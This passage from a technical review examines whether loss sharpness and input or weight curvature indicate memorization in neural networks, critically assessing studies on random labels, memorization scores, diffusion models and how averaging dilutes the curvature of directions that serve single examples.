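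Mason-Williams and colleagues also randomized the CIFAR-10 labels in steps of 20% and trained ResNet-18 until it fitted all of them. They computed sharpness on the original training set, with its correct labels. Their formula for the Fisher-Rao norm uses the gradient of the loss on the supplied labels, and a network that has learned wrong labels has large gradients on the correct ones. The norm rose from 0.031 with clean labels to 107.8 with 20% random labels, but much of this increase probably reflects disagreement with the correct labels rather than curvature at the point where training ended.

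Relative flatness avoids this problem because the outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, so the curvature there depends on the predictions and not on the labels. The measure rose from 33.7 with clean labels to 47.1 with fully random ones, a 40% increase. The training losses were close, at 0.000100 and 0.000109, so a difference in certainty probably explains only a small part of the increase. This is fairly clean evidence that random labels make the last layer sharper, but the effect is modest and the measure leaves out the rest of the network.

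The regularized networks from the previous section show a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, either without regularization or with both data augmentation (random crops and flips) and SAM. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Test accuracy, unregularized | Relative flatness, unregularized | Test accuracy, augmentation and SAM | Relative flatness, augmentation and SAM |
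|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 256 | 72.0% | 34.6 | 90.8% | 4,971 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 76.7% | 27.9 | 92.1% | 7,533 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 83.8% | 16.6 | 93.1% | 1,173 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 85.0% | 8.8 | 93.3% | 2,354 |

Among the unregularized networks, those trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size have flatter minima and better accuracy, as Jastrzębski and colleagues found. Within each row, the regularized network is far sharper and more accurate than the unregularized one. Mason-Williams and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

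Certainty may again explain some of the difference within rows. In the first row, the unregularized networks reached 100% training accuracy, while those trained with augmentation and SAM reached about 97.7%. The pattern is also not universal, since SAM alone did not make the networks significantly sharper on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

### Why random labels might raise sharpness

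A classifier's margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports that networks trained on random labels have much smaller margins than networks trained on true labels when their weights are scaled to a standard size. A network trained on random labels reaches a low loss by increasing its weights, rather than by separating the classes well as a network trained on true labels does.

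In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 8 and their gradients with respect to the weights by 4. The Gauss-Newton matrix contains products of two gradients, so it grows by a factor of 16 if the predictions stay equally certain. Larger outputs normally make predictions more certain, which lowers the curvature. But if a network trained on random labels needs larger weights just to reach the same loss as one trained on true labels, the two networks' predictions are similarly certain. The larger gradients can then make the random-label network sharper, provided its gradients weren't smaller to begin with.

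Neyshabur and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation. They divided four measures of weight size by the margin. All four were higher for networks trained on random labels, and the gap grew with the number of training examples. None of these studies held weight size fixed to see whether the difference in sharpness disappeared.

**Tighter decision boundaries.** Random labels often put similar images in different classes, so the output has to change over a short distance in input space. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so the output depends on x and W only through Wx. If g is the slope of an output with respect to Wx, its slope is Wᵀg with respect to the input and gxᵀ with respect to the weights. The output can therefore change steeply with the input because g is large, which also makes it change steeply with the weights, or because W is large. The experiment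 with the two circles tests this explanation most directly, because it narrows the boundary without changing any labels.

Random labels could increase the trace of the Hessian by making per-example gradients larger, because each example pushes the weights in a different direction. Jastrzębski and colleagues show that when the model's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of labels, the Hessian is close to the average outer product of the per-example gradients, so its trace is about their average squared length. They did not test this on random labels, and the approximation fails once the network has fitted them. The average outer product is the empirical Fisher, which at that point shrinks much faster than the curvature. This explanation is therefore more plausible during training than at its end.

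### Cause and indicator

To test the claim that memorization causes sharpness, an experimenter has to change the labels and keep everything else the same. The CIFAR-10 experiment with relative flatness comes close to this and supports the claim for the last layer. Neyshabur and colleagues' smaller cases are evidence against a general rule, at least for the worst-case measure they used. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the causal relationship between training, the learned function and the geometry of the minimum as unresolved.

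The other claim is that sharpness indicates memorization. This is a stronger claim, because it holds only if nothing else raises sharpness by a similar amount. Batch size, learning rate, the gap between classes and data augmentation all change sharpness. ResNet-18 had a relative flatness of 47.1 after memorizing fully random labels, but 2,903 after training on correct labels with augmentation, where its test accuracy was 88.6%. Higher values mean sharper minima, so choosing the sharper network would misidentify which one had memorized random labels.

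Networks with similar relative flatness can also differ widely in test accuracy. When SAM's radius ρ was 0.25, ResNet-18 had a relative flatness of 4,876 and a test accuracy of 83.5%. When ρ was 0.5, its relative flatness was 4,156 and its test accuracy was 62.9%.

Even a perfect correlation between sharpness and memorization across networks would not show where a network stores memorized content, because each of these studies summarizes a whole network, or its last layer, in one or two numbers. A larger trace could come from a few steep directions that store the random labels, or from a slight increase in curvature along millions of directions that remain nearly flat. The network could also store the labels in flat directions while larger weights increase the curvature along directions that all examples share.

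## Curvature around one example as a memorization score

A memorization score gives each training example its own number, unlike the sharpness of a whole network. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, compute one from the curvature of the loss with respect to an image's pixels. Merullo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that memorized examples are locally sharp, although their own method uses curvature with respect to the weights. The strength of that support depends on how well the score tracks memorization and how much input curvature indicates about weight curvature.

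### Computing the score

For an image x, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so H has about 9.4 million entries. Garg and colleagues avoid computing them by probing H with random vectors:

1. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Add hv to the image, with h = 0.001. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each one moves by a thousandth of the range.
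3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, at the original image and at the altered one. The difference is approximately hHv.
4. Square the length of this difference, and average over ten random vectors.
5. Repeat after every epoch (a pass through the training data), or every fourth epoch for ImageNet, and average over training.

The entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and square 1, so the average of ‖Hv‖² is Tr(H²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Garg and colleagues prefer this to the plain trace because they want to measure the size of the curvature regardless of its sign. Eigenvalues of 3 and −3 cancel in the trace but add 18 to Tr(H²). Squaring also gives more weight to concentrated curvature, so one eigenvalue of 10 adds 100 to Tr(H²), while ten eigenvalues of 1 add only 10.

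Their network is ResNet-18, which uses ReLU units. Between the kinks of these units, the outputs are linear in the pixels, so the residual term of the input Hessian vanishes and only the Gauss-Newton part remains. With two classes, the Hessian's one nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖g‖², where g is the slope of the difference between the two class scores with respect to the pixels. An image therefore scores high if its predicted probabilities are far from 0 and 1 and the difference between the class scores changes steeply around it. The image's label affects its score mainly through training.

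### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

Garg and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare their score with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional. The last column covers only the 5,000 CIFAR-100 examples and 50,000 ImageNet examples with the highest Feldman-Zhang scores.

| Dataset | Weight decay | All examples | Most memorized examples |
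|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0001 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | 0.0001 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | none | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Cosine similarity can be high for unrelated lists of positive numbers. Two independent lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75 at any length, but Garg and colleagues consider these values high because the lists have 50,000 and about 1.27 million entries. Unrelated lists would have a lower similarity if most scores were near zero, so these values probably reflect some real agreement, but a rank correlation would show it better. Selecting the most memorized examples also makes their scores more alike, which can raise the similarity by itself. Garg and colleagues also tuned h to maximize similarity with these same scores.

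Some independent support comes from a 2024 study by Zhao and Triantafillou. According to *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025), the study found a high correlation between memorization and easier-to-compute substitutes such as input curvature. The curvature score takes far less compute because it needs one trained network, while the Feldman-Zhang scores needed thousands.

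The two scores differ on duplicates. Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, as did 45 of the top 100 on ImageNet. The Feldman-Zhang scores did not flag them. Garg and colleagues believe that the network memorized these images, and that Feldman and Zhang may have missed them by stopping training too early. However, if two copies are identical, no network can fit both labels. At best, it can split the probability evenly between them, which keeps p(1 − p) at its maximum of 0.25. High curvature would then indicate conflicting labels rather than memorization.

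In a second test, Garg and colleagues gave wrong labels to between 1% and 10% of the training images and trained with weight decay. They measured how well each score separated the mislabeled images from clean ones. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random mislabeled image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. Low confidence is one minus the model's confidence, and Confident Learning finds label errors by cross-validation.

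| Dataset | Corrupted labels | Input curvature | Low confidence | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 84.2% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4% | 95.5% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 81.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4% | 88.3% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
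| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 84.6% |

This is better evidence than the cosine similarities, because the experimenters know which labels are wrong. But with 1% corruption on CIFAR-100, about 4,500 clean images still rank above the average corrupted one. Some of these are probably atypical images that the network also memorized.

### Why the score averages over training

On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then fell. Garg and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a small network and two spirals of points, 15 per class, with noise added to 30% of them. Curvature rose while training shifted the decision boundary to put the points on the correct side. After that the boundary barely changed, but the cross-entropy loss kept pushing the class scores apart. The softmax saturated, so small changes to the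 input hardly affected the gradient. In the two-class formula, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 divides Tr(H²) by about 640 if the slope g stays the same.

A score from the last epoch alone would therefore be small even for many memorized examples. Just before overfitting began, the score from a single epoch matched the Feldman-Zhang scores as well as the average over epochs did. After that, the match worsened, especially without weight decay. Even so, the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images had higher average curvature than the full training set at every epoch.

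An example that takes longer to fit keeps its curvature for more epochs, so the averaged score partly measures how long the example took to learn. This helps identify memorized examples, but it is less useful for explaining an edit to a finished network, where the curvature from earlier epochs may have disappeared.

### A theorem on curvature, memorization and privacy

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, prove an upper bound on the leave-one-out memorization score. With probability at least 1 − δ,

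|mem(A, S, i)| ≤ (1/L) E[Curv(zᵢ, S∖i)] + c₁

c₁ = (1/L) [(ρ/6) E‖α‖³ + mβ + (4m − 1)γ + 2(m − 1)Δ]

Here m is the number of training examples, and Curv(zᵢ, S∖i) is the trace of the input Hessian at example i for a model trained without that example. The theorem assumes that:

- The loss lies between 0 and L. For cross-entropy, 1 can replace L if the probability of a correct prediction is never exactly 0 or 1.
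- Removing one example changes the expected loss on new data by at most β.
- The training loss is within γ of the expected loss on new data, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The model's expected loss is within Δ of the ideal predictor's, for every training set.
- The input Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance between inputs.
- The dataset contains a second example that differs from example i by a small random displacement α.

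The proof compares the loss at the two neighboring examples. If α averages to zero, the slope term drops out and the curvature term remains.

A memorization score can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if its right-hand side is below 1. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, c₁ includes the term 199,999γ/L, which is below 1 only if γ is less than about 0.000005L. A network that fits its training set but makes errors on test images will have a far larger generalization gap. The average of ‖α‖³ is also positive unless the displacement α is always zero, so the ρ term doesn't vanish when α is Gaussian with mean zero, contrary to what Ravikumar and colleagues suggest.

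Even a tight upper bound would only rule out examples with high memorization and low curvature. High curvature could still occur without memorization.

Two further theorems concern differential privacy. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any set of resulting models by a factor of at most e^ε. If models trained with an example give its label with probability q, models trained without it do so with probability at least e^(−ε)q. The memorization score is therefore at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.63 for ε = 1 and 0.99995 for ε = 10. This bound does not depend on any of the assumptions listed above. The second theorem bounds the average input curvature over the data by L(m + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)) plus an offset that again grows with m.

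### What the tests of the theorem measure

For their main test, Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks that Feldman and Zhang had trained, each on a random 70% of the data. They measured input curvature at the end of training and averaged it over the networks. They sorted the examples into 50 bins by memorization score and plotted the average memorization in each bin against the maximum curvature. The relationship was close to linear except at the extremes, where ImageNet in particular deviated. The fit improved when they assumed that L shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in the bin.

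The maximum curvature in a bin comes from a single example, and it tends to be larger in bins with more examples. The minimum is the right value for testing this bound, because an example violates the bound when its memorization is high and its curvature is low. The plots of the maximum would look the same even if most of the highly memorized examples had almost no curvature.

The measurement also differs from the theorem in two ways. First, the average isn't restricted to models trained without the example, which are the ones the theorem concerns. Second, Ravikumar and colleagues measure Tr(H²) instead of the theorem's Tr(H) and treat the two as proportional, which they generally aren't.

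To test the privacy theorem, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ε from 5 to 100, and the average curvature closely followed the predicted curve. But 1 − e^(−ε) varies only from 0.993 to 1 over this range, so nearly all the curve's shape comes from L, which they modelled as a function of ε and fitted to the observed losses. They also trained 240 private networks to estimate memorization scores for the 500 most memorized CIFAR-100 images. These scores increased with ε but stayed well below the bound of 1 − e^(−ε).

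### Manipulated scores

Do and colleagues consider data markets, where a seller could earn more for examples with high memorization scores. In their most effective attack, the seller replaces an image's pixel matrix with its pseudoinverse (a generalization of the matrix inverse), rescales the result to valid pixel values and keeps the label. When the training set contained ten such images, their average curvature score in ResNet-18 rose by 0.20 on MNIST, 0.35 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The averages for unaltered images were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.09.

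The curvature score may have been right about these images. Do and colleagues also estimated leave-one-out scores from 100 models, and these rose by 0.51 on MNIST and 0.47 on SVHN. The networks had memorized the altered images, so the attack mainly undermines the use of memorization scores as prices.

In another comparison, however, the curvature score ranked two kinds of altered images in the wrong order. Do and colleagues altered 100 CIFAR-10 images, either with the pseudoinverse attack or by replacing them with images from a different dataset. Curvature rose by 0.14 for the replacement images and 0.08 for the pseudoinverse images, but leave-one-out scores rose by only 0.02 for the replacements and by 0.20 for the pseudoinverse images.

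### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many steps. It trains by reconstructing clean images from noisy copies, and its loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the input curvature of this loss, again as Tr(H²). They trained models on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces, and on ImageNet subsets of 128 to 4,096 images. To measure memorization, they generated 10,000 images and counted those much closer to their nearest training image than to the second nearest.

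Mean curvature over the training images rose during training, along with the share of memorized outputs. In classifiers it falls late in training, probably because their loss includes a softmax that saturates, while squared error does not. The rise began before memorization did, so it can't be used to tell when memorization starts. For the face models, memorization began rising quickly when the curvature of held-out images separated from that of training images. Sule and colleagues propose stopping training when the relative gap between the two peaks, but acknowledge that memorization was already high by then.

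The results for individual images are weaker. When memorization began, the training images the model copied had higher curvature than those it didn't. Later, the model copied every training image, and curvature didn't predict which ones it copied more often.

Sule and colleagues also prove a bound on how much an example's loss changes when it is left out of training. Its main term is the curvature around the example, in the model trained without it, multiplied by the squared distance to the nearest other training image. This term can therefore be small even for an image with high curvature, if the image has a close neighbor. They describe the bound as a plausibility argument and note that its constant can grow with the size of the dataset, as in the 2024 theorem. They checked the bound by removing the ten most memorized images and retraining. Curvature around these images roughly tracked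 the loss difference for most of training, but the two moved in opposite directions toward the end.

Other work on diffusion models uses the curvature of the learned log-density, log p(x), which describes how quickly the model's probability falls off around an image. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the second derivative of the log-density is −1/σ², so a narrow peak has strongly negative curvature. Jeon, Kim and No (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, looked for such peaks at memorized images. They trained a model on MNIST with one image of a 9 repeated many times and many different 3s. The Hessian of the log-density, its matrix of second derivatives, had more negative eigenvalues at the memorized 9 than at the 3s, and they were larger in magnitude, even at the first step of generation.

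Log-density curvature describes the distribution of the model's outputs, while loss curvature describes how the reconstruction error changes as a training image changes. With a suitable weighting of the noise levels, the negative log-density equals the loss plus a constant and a gap term. The two curvatures can differ because the gap varies between images.

High log-density curvature doesn't always mean memorization either. In *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the example of a prompt that asks for a black background. Those pixels hardly vary between generated images, so the curvature there is high without any copying. Kim and Lee correct for this by subtracting the curvature of an underfitted model, such as the same model at an earlier stage of training. The classifier score has no such correction, and the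 MNIST images with the highest curvature include 4s that look like 9s and 1s that look like 7s.

### From input curvature to weight curvature

In a footnote, Merullo and colleagues treat the difference between input and weight curvature as unimportant for their point. In a network's first layer we can compare the two exactly, because the input x and the weights W both act on the loss through z = Wx. Let H_z be the Hessian of one example's loss with respect to z. Changing the input by dx changes z by W dx, so the input Hessian is WᵀH_zW. Changing the weights by dW changes z by dW x. If we stack the columns of W into one long vector, the weight Hessian is the Kronecker product xxᵀ ⊗ H_z, a grid of copies of H_z in which the copy in row i and column j has the factor xᵢxⱼ. The traces are

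input: Tr(WᵀH_zW)

weights: ‖x‖² Tr(H_z)

These formulas hold for a fully connected layer. A convolution applies the same weights at many positions, which adds terms for pairs of positions.

The input trace and the weight trace can rank examples differently. Suppose W is diag(10, 1) and two examples have inputs of length 1. If H_z is diag(1, 0) for the first example and diag(0, 2) for the second, the first has the larger input trace (100 versus 2) but the smaller weight trace (1 versus 2). The rankings always agree if all inputs have the same length and the rows of W are orthogonal and equally long.

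If H_z has no negative eigenvalues, the input trace is at most ‖W‖² Tr(H_z), where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The weight trace is therefore at least ‖x‖²/‖W‖² times the input trace. High input curvature implies some curvature in the first layer's weights, but low input curvature doesn't imply that the loss is flat in those weights.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive a corresponding bound for slopes. The output's slope with respect to the input x is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times its slope with respect to the first layer's weights W. The two slopes were strongly correlated in their experiments on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the experiments compared networks trained with different learning rates or batch sizes, so the correlation doesn't show that the two slopes rank examples within a single network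 the same way. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) and *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) also use weight curvature to bound sensitivity to the input.

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network, as Dinh and colleagues do, changes the trace of the first layer's weight Hessian but not the input Hessian. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) gives this kind of dependence on weight scaling as a reason to measure sharpness in input space.

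The footnote is reasonable if it means only that the loss on a memorized example can be sharply curved. But Merullo and colleagues also need the sharp weight directions to differ between examples, and input curvature can't show that. In the first layer, the overlap between two examples' weight Hessians, measured by the trace of their product, is (x₁ᵀx₂)² times the overlap between their H_z matrices. The weight overlap is zero if the inputs are orthogonal, even if the two input Hessians are identical. Merullo and colleagues also edit deeper layers, where the same formulas hold with the layer's incoming activations in place of x. In those layers, the formulas relate weight curvature to curvature in the activations, not in the pixels.

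### Scores computed on the weights

The length of an example's loss gradient with respect to the weights is a simpler score, and Garg and colleagues mention earlier work that used gradients to rate the importance of examples. The squared length equals the trace of the example's empirical Fisher matrix, and it shrinks faster than the curvature as the network fits the example. Gradient length therefore becomes uninformative about a well-fitted example sooner than curvature does.

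Self-influence is the effect of a training example on the model's own prediction for it. As Do and colleagues point out, the Feldman-Zhang score measures this effect by retraining. Influence functions estimate it without retraining, from gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is now the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights and H is the weight Hessian of the average loss. In the two-weight model, whose curvatures are 8 and 2, gᵀH⁻¹g is 1/8 for a gradient of length 1 along the steep eigenvector and 1/2 for one along the flat eigenvector. So among examples with gradients of equal length, the estimate is largest for those whose gradients lie along directions where the average loss is flattest. Merullo and colleagues expect to find memorized content in such flat directions.

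In deep networks, dividing by eigenvalues near zero makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in them. Ravikumar and colleagues note that the theory assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Like Garg and colleagues, they compare input curvature with the Feldman-Zhang scores, but not with gradient length or influence-function estimates. Each of these scores reduces an example to one number, whereas projecting out the Fisher directions of single examples tests the directions themselves.

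## Why averaging flattens the directions that serve one example

Merullo and colleagues explain why memorized content ranks low in average curvature with an informal argument, not a formal proof. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The loss on each memorized example curves sharply along some direction in weight space.
2. This direction differs from one memorized example to the next.
3. General mechanisms use the same directions for many examples.
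4. In the average over a dataset, directions that serve a single memorized example therefore have low curvature, and directions that serve many examples have high curvature.

How flat a direction is in the average loss depends mostly on how many examples use it. It depends much less on how sharp the loss on a memorized example is, and a sharper loss on that example makes the direction less flat in the average.

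### Dilution and cancellation

According to Merullo and colleagues, the sharp directions of individual examples "largely cancel in the average". Cancelling requires opposite signs, and gradients do have them: at a minimum of the average loss, the examples' gradients add up to zero. Curvature in the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices behaves differently. For a network with one output and half the squared error as its loss, the average curvature along a direction u of length 1 is

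uᵀFu = (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ·u)²

where gᵢ is the gradient of the output on example i. (For a softmax classifier, gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's predictions, and the average also runs over the draws.) Every term is a square, so no example can reduce what another contributes. If gᵢ·u is 1 for one example and −1 for another, the projections average to 0 but their squares average to 1.

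A direction that serves only one example becomes flat under averaging because that example's squared gradient is divided by n, the number of examples, while the other examples add nothing. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* correctly describes this dilution as suppression by a factor of about 1/n.

Only the residual term of the full Hessian can cancel when averaged across examples, because it multiplies the second derivatives of the outputs by the loss's slopes with respect to those outputs, which can be positive or negative. For example, a network with output w₁w₂ and both weights at 1 has errors of −3 and 3 on two copies of the same input with targets of 4 and −2. The residual matrix has rows (0, −3) and (−3, 0) for the first copy and rows (0, 3) and (3, 0) for the second, so the average is zero. The Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) for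 both copies, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

This kind of cancellation does not affect Merullo and colleagues' ranking, which uses an approximation of the Fisher matrix and so leaves out the residual term. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, leaving out this term makes no difference.

The residual term matters more across a whole network. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) found that in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, this term was never negligible compared with the Gauss-Newton matrix and accounted for most of the Hessian's small eigenvalues. A direction that is flat in the Fisher matrix may therefore not be equally flat in the loss.

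### A calculation with 1,000 examples

Suppose a network has one output, uses half the squared error as its loss, and has 1,000 training examples. On 900 of them, the output's gradient has length 1 and lies along one shared direction. The other 100 are memorized, and the gradient on each has length 3 and lies along a private direction at right angles to all the other directions. The curvature on a single example is the squared length of its gradient, so it is 1 for an ordinary example and 9 for a memorized one.

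In the average over all 1,000 examples, the curvature along the shared direction is 900 × 1²/1,000 = 0.9, and along each private direction it is 3²/1,000 = 0.009. The average loss is therefore 100 times flatter along a private direction than along the shared one, even though the loss on a memorized example is nine times as curved as the loss on an ordinary one.

Averaging spreads out the private curvature but preserves the trace, so the 100 private directions together still have a curvature of 0.9, as much as the shared direction. An edit that kept the steepest directions until it had 60% of the total curvature would keep the shared direction and 20 of the private ones.

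More generally, let m examples have a gradient of length s along a shared direction, and let one example have a gradient of length t along a private direction. The average curvatures are ms²/n and t²/n, so the private direction outranks the shared one only if

t² > ms², or t > s√m

With 900 examples sharing a direction, a memorized example would need a gradient more than 30 times as long as an ordinary one.

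The size of the dataset, n, drops out of this condition. Adding examples that use neither direction flattens both by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. A private direction falls in the ranking when more examples use the shared one, which happens as the dataset grows if the shared mechanism serves a fixed fraction of the data. Merullo and colleagues average over about 20 million tokens. A mechanism that serves 1% of them has m = 200,000, and a private direction could outrank it only with a gradient about 447 times as long. If the sample doesn't include the memorized passage, the passage contributes no curvature.

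### Do many examples share the steepest directions?

In image classifiers, the high-curvature directions that examples share mostly reflect their class. Papyan found that the Hessian of VGG11 had a few large eigenvalues, about one per class, that were well separated from the rest and came from the Gauss-Newton matrix. To trace them further, he took the gradient each image would have under every possible label, weighted it by the model's probability for that label, and averaged these gradients within classes. When he subtracted the matrix built from the class averages, the large eigenvalues disappeared.

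*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) uses the same method to divide the spectrum into four parts. The numbers in the table are for ten classes, as in CIFAR-10.

| Part of the spectrum | Number of eigenvalues | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | Average gradient over all classes |
| Next group | 9 | Differences between class averages |
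| Small separate group | 90 | Differences between pairs of actual and possible classes |
| Main bulk | The rest | Variation among images within each pair |

Class averages dominate the average curvature because many images contribute to each one. If all 5,000 training images in one CIFAR-10 class have projection a onto some direction, and no other images project onto it, the average curvature along that direction is a²/10. A single image with the same projection produces only a²/50,000. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) predicts the sizes of the large eigenvalues from such averages alone. *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) proves that the class structure arises in a simplified model, a deep linear network whose input features are free to vary.

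This is good evidence that shared directions rank at the top, at least when the shared property is a class label. It is weaker evidence about the bottom of the ranking, because the main bulk contains the peculiarities of every image, whether or not the network memorized it. A language model has no small set of classes, so its highest-curvature directions may have a different origin.

Gradient alignment provides another test, because if two examples share a direction, a training step on one should change the loss on the other. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) measured the cosine between the loss gradients of pairs of images. On Fashion-MNIST, gradients at first agreed only within a class, and agreement between classes grew with training. On CIFAR-100, gradients agreed more between related classes than between unrelated ones. Once the networks began to overfit, agreement fell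 towards zero even within classes.

That fall would happen even if examples weren't moving onto private directions, because the loss gradients must sum to nearly zero near a minimum. An example's loss gradient is its error times its output gradient, so two examples with the same output gradient and errors of 0.1 and −0.1 have loss gradients with a cosine of −1, even though the loss curves along the same direction for both. Alignment between loss gradients is therefore informative during training, but we can infer little from it about curvature at the end.

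### When memorized examples overlap

In a space with millions of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. With 11 million weights, the typical cosine between them is about 0.0003. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) makes the related point that strongly opposed gradients are rare in high dimensions. But a network's gradients aren't random directions, because they all pass through the same layers, so any overlap between memorized examples has to be measured.

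*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) develops a hypothesis from *Coherent Gradients* (2020) that training changes the weights most where the examples' gradients agree. The paper illustrates this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and one feature common to all four. In the "random" dataset, each example has only its own feature.

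With real data, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1.25, three of 0.25 and two of 0. With random data, it has four eigenvalues of 0.25 and two of 0. The private directions have a curvature of 0.25 in both cases, but with random data they are the steepest directions. Dilution therefore makes memorized content rank low only in a network that has also learned something general.

Chatterjee and Zielinski then trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet and on a version with every image replaced by random noise. They measured how many examples, on average, benefit from a training step on one of them, counting the example itself, so the measure is 1 if all gradients are at right angles to each other. On real images it rose from about 1 to about 40 within the first few epochs, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and returned to about 1 at the end. On noise, the gradients were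 much less similar.

AlexNet, an older classifier, was an exception. Its gradients on noise became surprisingly similar late in training, though less so than on real images. The first few layers had the expected values near 1 on noise, but in the later, fully connected layers, the values for noise and real images were comparable. This is plausible because the gradient of a class score with respect to the last layer's weights is that layer's input. Once a network has learned to produce similar activations for images with the same assigned label, their gradients in that layer are also similar.

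Different examples are unavoidably sensitive to some of the same directions in weight space. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 1.01 multiplies every output by 1.01. Every example with nonzero outputs is therefore sensitive to the direction that scales the layer up, including examples with random labels. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) measured how closely examples' gradients align with the weights when all CIFAR-10 labels are random. Average alignment rose sharply as the network began to memorize, and it stayed high.

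Indirect evidence also suggests that memorizing uses more directions than learning a pattern does. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the inner layers of a small network had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. Rank here describes the weights, not the curvature of the loss.

The most direct test is in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, which uses a ResNet-20 classifier that had memorized 500 noise images along with CIFAR-10. The experiment computes the Fisher matrix of one image, removes its top eigenvectors from the weights, and measures the effect on other images. Removing one eigenvector of a noise image's matrix lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 98.4%, and removing nine lowered it to 75.6%. So the noise images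 shared directions, perhaps because they resemble one another more than they resemble photographs.

Images with wrong labels showed almost no such effect. With nine eigenvectors of one mislabeled image's matrix removed, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabeled images their assigned labels. The second premise therefore seems more likely to hold for wrong labels than for noise, although accuracy would miss overlaps too small to change a prediction.

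Memorized directions rank higher by curvature when examples share them. If k memorized examples use the same direction with gradients of length t, its average curvature is kt²/n. If all 100 memorized examples in the 1,000-example calculation used one direction, its curvature would be 0.9, the same as the general mechanism's. Partial overlap has a smaller effect. If every pair of memorized gradients had a cosine of 0.1, one direction would have a curvature of about 0.098, and the other 99 would have 0.0081 each. The same arithmetic applies to repeated text, because each copy in the sample counts as another example.

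Large gradients can't replace this kind of agreement. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) compares groups of outlying examples displaced in a common direction with groups displaced equally far in random directions. The groups with a common direction gained an advantage from training in the regime where the top eigenvalue hovers around 2/η, but the advantage collapsed when the directions were random.

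### Saturation

The loss on a memorized example doesn't have to be sharply curved after training. For a softmax classifier, the example's Fisher matrix contains the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose trace is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This trace is 0.5 for a 50/50 prediction and 0.0198 for a 99/1 prediction. If the output gradients stay the same, the curvature therefore falls about 25-fold between the two predictions. The gradients would have to become about five times as long to offset this.

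Papyan's measurements show the same pattern for a whole dataset. When he trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues grew relative to the residual term until the training error stopped falling quickly. After that, they shrank until they were negligible compared with the residual term.

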